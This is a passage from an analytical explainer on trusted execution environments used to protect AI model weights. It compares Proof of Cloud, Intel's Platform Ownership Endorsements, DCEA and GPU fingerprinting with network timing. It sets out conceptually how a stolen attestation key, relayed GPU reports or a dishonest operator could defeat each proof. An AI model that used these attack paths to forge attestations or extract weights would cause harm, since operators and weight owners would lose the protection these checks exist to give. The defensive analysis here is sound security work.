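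The two sides mostly agree about what the hardware does but disagree about what customers are buying. Excluding physical attacks matters little to a customer who trusts the operator's building and wants protection from hackers, but it leaves a customer who bought a TEE because they distrust the operator without the main protection they paid for. The security researcher HD Moore told Goodin he was surprised that the chipmakers put physical access out of scope "when it's the entire point".

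### How hard the attack is in a guarded data centre

The best argument for the chipmakers' position is that large data centres are hard to attack unnoticed. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes Google's armed guards, biometric checks, constant surveillance and six layers of access control. An attacker would have to bring in equipment, install it on a live server and get the data out. Several people would probably know, and any of them could report it.

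The attacker also needs administrator rights on the host. In a large cloud, the technicians who open servers may not be the people who administer them, so the attack might require two insiders. A provider that attacked its own machines would risk its reputation and future revenue, and *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) assumes that this loss would far exceed any gain.

These are good reasons to expect few attacks, but they don't rule out a single brief one. One version of the TEE.fail equipment fits in a 17-inch briefcase. Goodin puts the time needed at three minutes and the Ritual developer at about 15, and either would fit into a repair visit. The attacker doesn't have to reconnect the device afterwards, so the guards have only one chance to catch the attack.

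The argument from reputation is also weaker if a government secretly orders the provider to help. The Ritual developer cites national security letters, which are US demands for records that can forbid the recipient to tell its customer. The government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. But a demand for records is very different from an order to install a probe, and Goodin says it's unclear whether governments could force services to attack their own TEEs.

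### What a leaked key changes for three owners

A laboratory with servers in its own building knows where they are, so its broker can list them all and refuse connections from outside. A key stolen from somebody else's server then doesn't help a thief. If the broker instead accepts any genuine Intel chip, an intruder on the laboratory's network who has copied the encrypted weights could use the stolen key to request the weight key. Employees who can both open a server and administer it are also a risk, because they could extract a key from a machine on the list.

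A company that rents from a large cloud faces a different threat, because a thief can avoid the cloud's guards by buying a secondhand server, extracting its PCK at home and forging reports that look as good as the cloud's. The thief still needs the encrypted weights and a way to contact the broker. But if the broker accepts any genuine chip, the physical security the company pays for doesn't prevent this attack. Proof of ownership helps most here, because it lets the broker accept only the cloud's machines.

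The large clouds differ in how well they prove that a machine is in their data centers. According to the Ritual developer, Microsoft's Azure gives each confidential virtual machine a TPM key with a Microsoft certificate, which shows that the machine is in Azure. Amazon signs the whole attestation for its Nitro system, but Nitro doesn't encrypt memory and so doesn't protect against an Amazon insider at the server. Google signs certificates for its virtual TPMs, but at the time of the essay it didn't sign anything tying an ordinary TDX or SEV-SNP report to its own hardware. Since Google publishes its firmware, someone could run it on a server in a basement and get a report that looks like one from Google's cloud.

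When a model runs on unknown hosts, an attestation key leaked from another machine adds little risk, because the host's operator already has the encrypted weights and can extract a key from their own machine.

Using more hosts makes this worse, because every host that receives the weights is another place where they can leak. More hosts do help when the owner only wants to check the result of a computation, since one honest host will reveal a false answer. Blockchain networks with unknown operators have drawn a similar conclusion. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that every network that published a response to WireTap or TEE.fail either already had controls on who could join or added them.

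The company in the running example is between the second and third cases. It knows its operator's name and has a contract, but it doesn't want the safety of its weights to depend on the operator's honesty.

### Proof of Cloud and its list of machines

Proof of Cloud is an alliance that keeps a register of TEE hardware, and it shares its name with the paper by Rezabek and colleagues. It relies on an identifier that Intel gives each processor and that appears in every quote. The check has three steps:

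1. People acting as witnesses confirm that a particular machine is under a particular provider's control, and the alliance adds its processor identifier to the register.
2. The machine's CPU signs a quote in the usual way, under a certificate chain that leads to Intel.
3. A verifier reads the identifier in the quote and looks for it in the register.

The witnesses judge who has custody of a server, which Intel can't do. The register rejects a key stolen from an unlisted server, because the thief can't change the identifier Intel certified, but it accepts a key stolen from a listed one.

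Critics object that users can't see why a machine is on the list. A witness might have listed it because they trusted its owner, without examining the hardware. Even if the witness did examine it, the owner could tamper with it afterward. The Ritual developer adds that inspecting machines one at a time doesn't scale, and that the public log promised in the alliance's charter had no search interface. Phala, whose software Chuang and colleagues attacked, is among the companies behind the effort and runs one of the services that check quotes.

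The alliance plans two further levels. Level 2 would add evidence from a TPM, and level 3 would monitor machines continuously. Only level 1 was operating when the essay appeared.

### Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement

Intel's scheme replaces the witnesses with a Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE), a statement that a particular Intel server belongs to a named organisation, signed by the owner or someone acting for it. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* describes how a cloud provider would use a POE. Flashbots runs BuilderNet and helped design a competing proof.

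1. Each processor has a permanent registration number. The provider records these numbers in an inventory as the hardware passes through its supply chain.
2. At first startup, the server generates a platform instance identity (PIID), which a factory reset can replace.
3. Intel signs a manifest that links the PIID to the registration numbers of the processors in that server.
4. The provider compares the manifest with its inventory and signs an endorsement containing the PIID, the owner's name and an expiry date.
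5. The server's quote includes the PIID. The broker's verifier looks for an endorsement with the same PIID and reports the owner's name.

The broker must also decide whose endorsements to accept. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) allows the signer and the named owner to be different organisations and doesn't define who may sign for whom. If a broker accepted signatures from many small hosts and checked only the owner's name, one of those hosts could endorse its own server as belonging to a well-known cloud provider.

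An endorsement is evidence of who owns a server, but it doesn't show where the server is. Flashbots points out that a stolen server keeps its PIID unless the thief resets it. Its quotes therefore still match its endorsement after it has left the data centre. A dishonest operator could also sell endorsed machines to an attacker without resetting them.

The factory reset helps after a theft but may not be enough. Suppose a provider endorses a server in June 2026 for five years, the default in Intel's software. A technician copies the server's PCK in January 2027. The provider finds out in March, resets the server and signs an endorsement for its new PIID. The technician still has the old PCK, its certificate and a copy of the old endorsement. These three still match one another, so forged reports could keep matching the old endorsement until it expires in June 2031.

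The Ritual developer says forged reports under the old identity fail when checked against current endorsements. That is right only if the broker refuses old endorsements that haven't yet expired. Bronk and colleagues define no way to revoke a single endorsement within the scheme. Either Intel must revoke the old PCK certificate, or the provider must revoke the certificate behind the endorsement's signature, which invalidates every other endorsement that certificate signed. The draft suggests giving each fleet, tenant or batch its own signing authority to limit the disruption.

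Endorsements that expire sooner would help more. If they lasted 30 days, the technician's copy would stop working within a month even if nobody noticed the theft, as long as the provider stopped renewing the endorsement or had reset the server. A provider with 10,000 servers would have to sign about 333 new endorsements a day, which is little work for a computer.

A reset before the first endorsement could also protect against some earlier tampering. If the reset replaces the PCK as well as the PIID, a key copied in a warehouse will no longer match. But the reset wouldn't remove a hidden probe, which could extract the new key too.

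### Tying the report to a data centre's TPM

Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), the design by Rezabek and colleagues, combines Intel's signature with one from a TPM that the cloud provider has certified. It works on servers where the provider manages the host software and on "bare-metal" servers, where the customer or another company installs it. The bare-metal version works like this:

1. The provider signs a certificate for the TPM's endorsement key, which vouches that the TPM is in its data centre.
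2. As the server starts, a feature of Intel's processors measures the firmware, the kernel and the virtual TPM program, and records the hashes in the physical TPM.
3. The TPM creates an attestation key that works only if those hashes have the approved values.
4. The CVM puts a hash of that key's public half in its CPU report, which Intel's quoting enclave signs.
5. The broker sends a nonce for both reports. It checks the two signatures, the nonces and the hash of the TPM key, and checks that the startup measurements in the reports agree.

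This gives the broker evidence about the host's software, which POE does not provide. It also defends against an attacker who runs a genuine CVM in a basement and forwards TPM requests to an honest cloud server. The two machines would normally have different TPM keys and measurements, and the approved host software in the cloud shouldn't answer requests from outside.

When the provider manages the host, it also runs the virtual TPM and issues the TPM's certificate. Rezabek and colleagues acknowledge that the proof then depends more on the provider's conduct than on hardware.

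DCEA's security proof assumes that nobody can forge a hardware signature, so it doesn't cover a stolen PCK. A thief could try renting a server in the same cloud, getting a report from its TPM, and forging a CPU report with the matching key hash and measurements. The thief would still have to get the TPM report despite the approved host software, but the forged CPU report would pass the check for Intel's signature. DCEA is therefore better at showing that a machine is in a guarded place, where key theft is less likely, than at limiting the harm from a key that has already been stolen.

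BuilderNet used TPM data from Azure in its checks, and Chuang and colleagues found that they could forge data that passed. A stolen Intel key makes such a forgery possible whenever the verifier trusts a TPM key only because the CPU report contains its hash. The thief generates a key pair, puts the public key's hash in a forged CPU report and signs whatever TPM data they like. Requiring a Microsoft certificate for the TPM key would block this, because the thief can't sign one with an Intel key.

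### Fingerprinting a GPU and timing its network connection

The CPU schemes don't identify the GPU. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, a June 2026 preprint, proposes a check that a customer can run without administrator rights or NVIDIA's keys.

1. The customer runs a program that measures how many clock cycles each of the GPU's processing blocks takes to reach different parts of memory.
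2. The program condenses the results into a fingerprint, which the customer compares with one recorded earlier.
3. Computers at known locations measure how long a message takes to reach the server and return.
4. The customer hashes the fingerprint, the program and the network results together, so that nobody can later change one of them without changing the hash.

Although the preprint calls the result a certificate, no hardware key signs the measurements.

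The fingerprint was stable, typically varying by 0.09 cycles during six hours at full load on an RTX 5090. The method also distinguished an RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000 every time, but those are different products. The experiment didn't compare two GPUs of the same model, which is the test an owner would need to detect a swap between two H100s. The preprint relies on earlier research for that comparison.

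Checking the GPU model may be easier. On a B200, the processing blocks fell into two groups of 74. Reaching memory took 278 cycles in the same half of the chip and 308 in the other half. An older V100 showed no such division, so an operator who billed for a B200 and supplied a V100 would probably fail the check.

The network test relies on the fact that signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second:

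maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × 200,000 km/s

The measuring point nearest the B200 got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, so whatever replied was within 79 kilometres of it. Combining 168 measurements placed the server within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and ruled out 11 false locations. An operator can add delay to make a server seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster.

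A circle with a radius of 44 kilometres covers about 6,000 square kilometres, so it can include many garages as well as a guarded data centre. The test also times a network port rather than the GPU, so an operator could put a small computer at the approved site to answer the timing messages and forward the rest of the work to a GPU elsewhere.

The preprint argues that the fingerprint prevents this kind of relay, because a GPU at the approved site would have a different fingerprint. This would stop someone who substitutes another GPU's measurements, but not someone who forwards the real GPU's answers. A full measurement of the B200 takes about 2.5 seconds, long enough for a signal in fibre to go around the Earth 12 times, so the fingerprint can't be part of the sub-millisecond exchange that establishes the distance.

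An operator with a stolen PCK wouldn't need the relay, because they could forge a report that the approved measuring program was running and send a fingerprint recorded earlier. The preprint says its guarantee isn't tamper-proof and presents the method as a check on cooperative hosts.

### How each proof handles theft and dishonesty

The verdicts below are inferences from the published designs, on the assumption that the broker uses each proof as intended and still accepts ordinary CPU and GPU reports.

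| Proof | Stolen PCK | GPU report relayed beside a forged CPU report | Dishonest operator | Machine tampered with before listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of Cloud, level 1 | Rejects keys from unlisted machines only | Not detected if the PCK is from a listed machine | A witness might notice during a visit, but not afterwards | Detected only if the witness inspects the hardware well |
| POE | Rejects keys from unendorsed machines only | Not detected if the PCK is from an endorsed machine | Not detected | A reset may retire a copied key, but doesn't remove a probe |
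| DCEA | Outside its assumptions; the thief also needs acceptable TPM data | Not detected if the thief has that TPM data | On bare metal, detects altered host software at startup, but not a physical attack | Outside its assumptions |
| GPU fingerprint and network timing | Not detected if the thief supplies recorded measurements | Not detected if the thief supplies recorded measurements | Not reliably detected | Not detected, because the first fingerprint describes the tampered machine |

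Proof of Cloud and POE are therefore much more useful to an owner who rents from a large cloud, where the accepted machines are guarded, than to one who uses an unknown host.

### What Intel has released and what covers GPUs

Intel has released tools for POE since *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reported that they hadn't shipped. In *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, an undated post on Intel's forum, the moderator Benny_Intel announced a first version that could only extract the identifiers. By 23 July 2026, Bronk and colleagues had described open-source programs that create and sign endorsements and check them against a quote.

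The format is still a draft, which three Intel employees wrote and submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force. It expires on 24 January 2027 unless they renew or replace it. Endorsements are separate files that operators have to distribute themselves. Intel plans to put them inside its quotes eventually, and the Ritual developer expects operators to wait for that instead of building a system they would soon discard. Flashbots knew of no timetable for deployment.

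POE covers only Intel's SGX and TDX platforms, so an endorsement identifies the owner of the server's CPU but doesn't identify the GPU. Flashbots says that the design doesn't depend on features unique to Intel and that other manufacturers could adopt it. Each of NVIDIA's GPUs has its own device certificate, which is the basic requirement. A provider could sign a statement that it owns the GPU identified by that certificate.

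Such a statement would let the broker refuse GPUs from outside the provider's fleet. But someone with a PCK from an endorsed server could still relay the report of an endorsed GPU in another rack, and the broker would see the same trusted owner for both chips.
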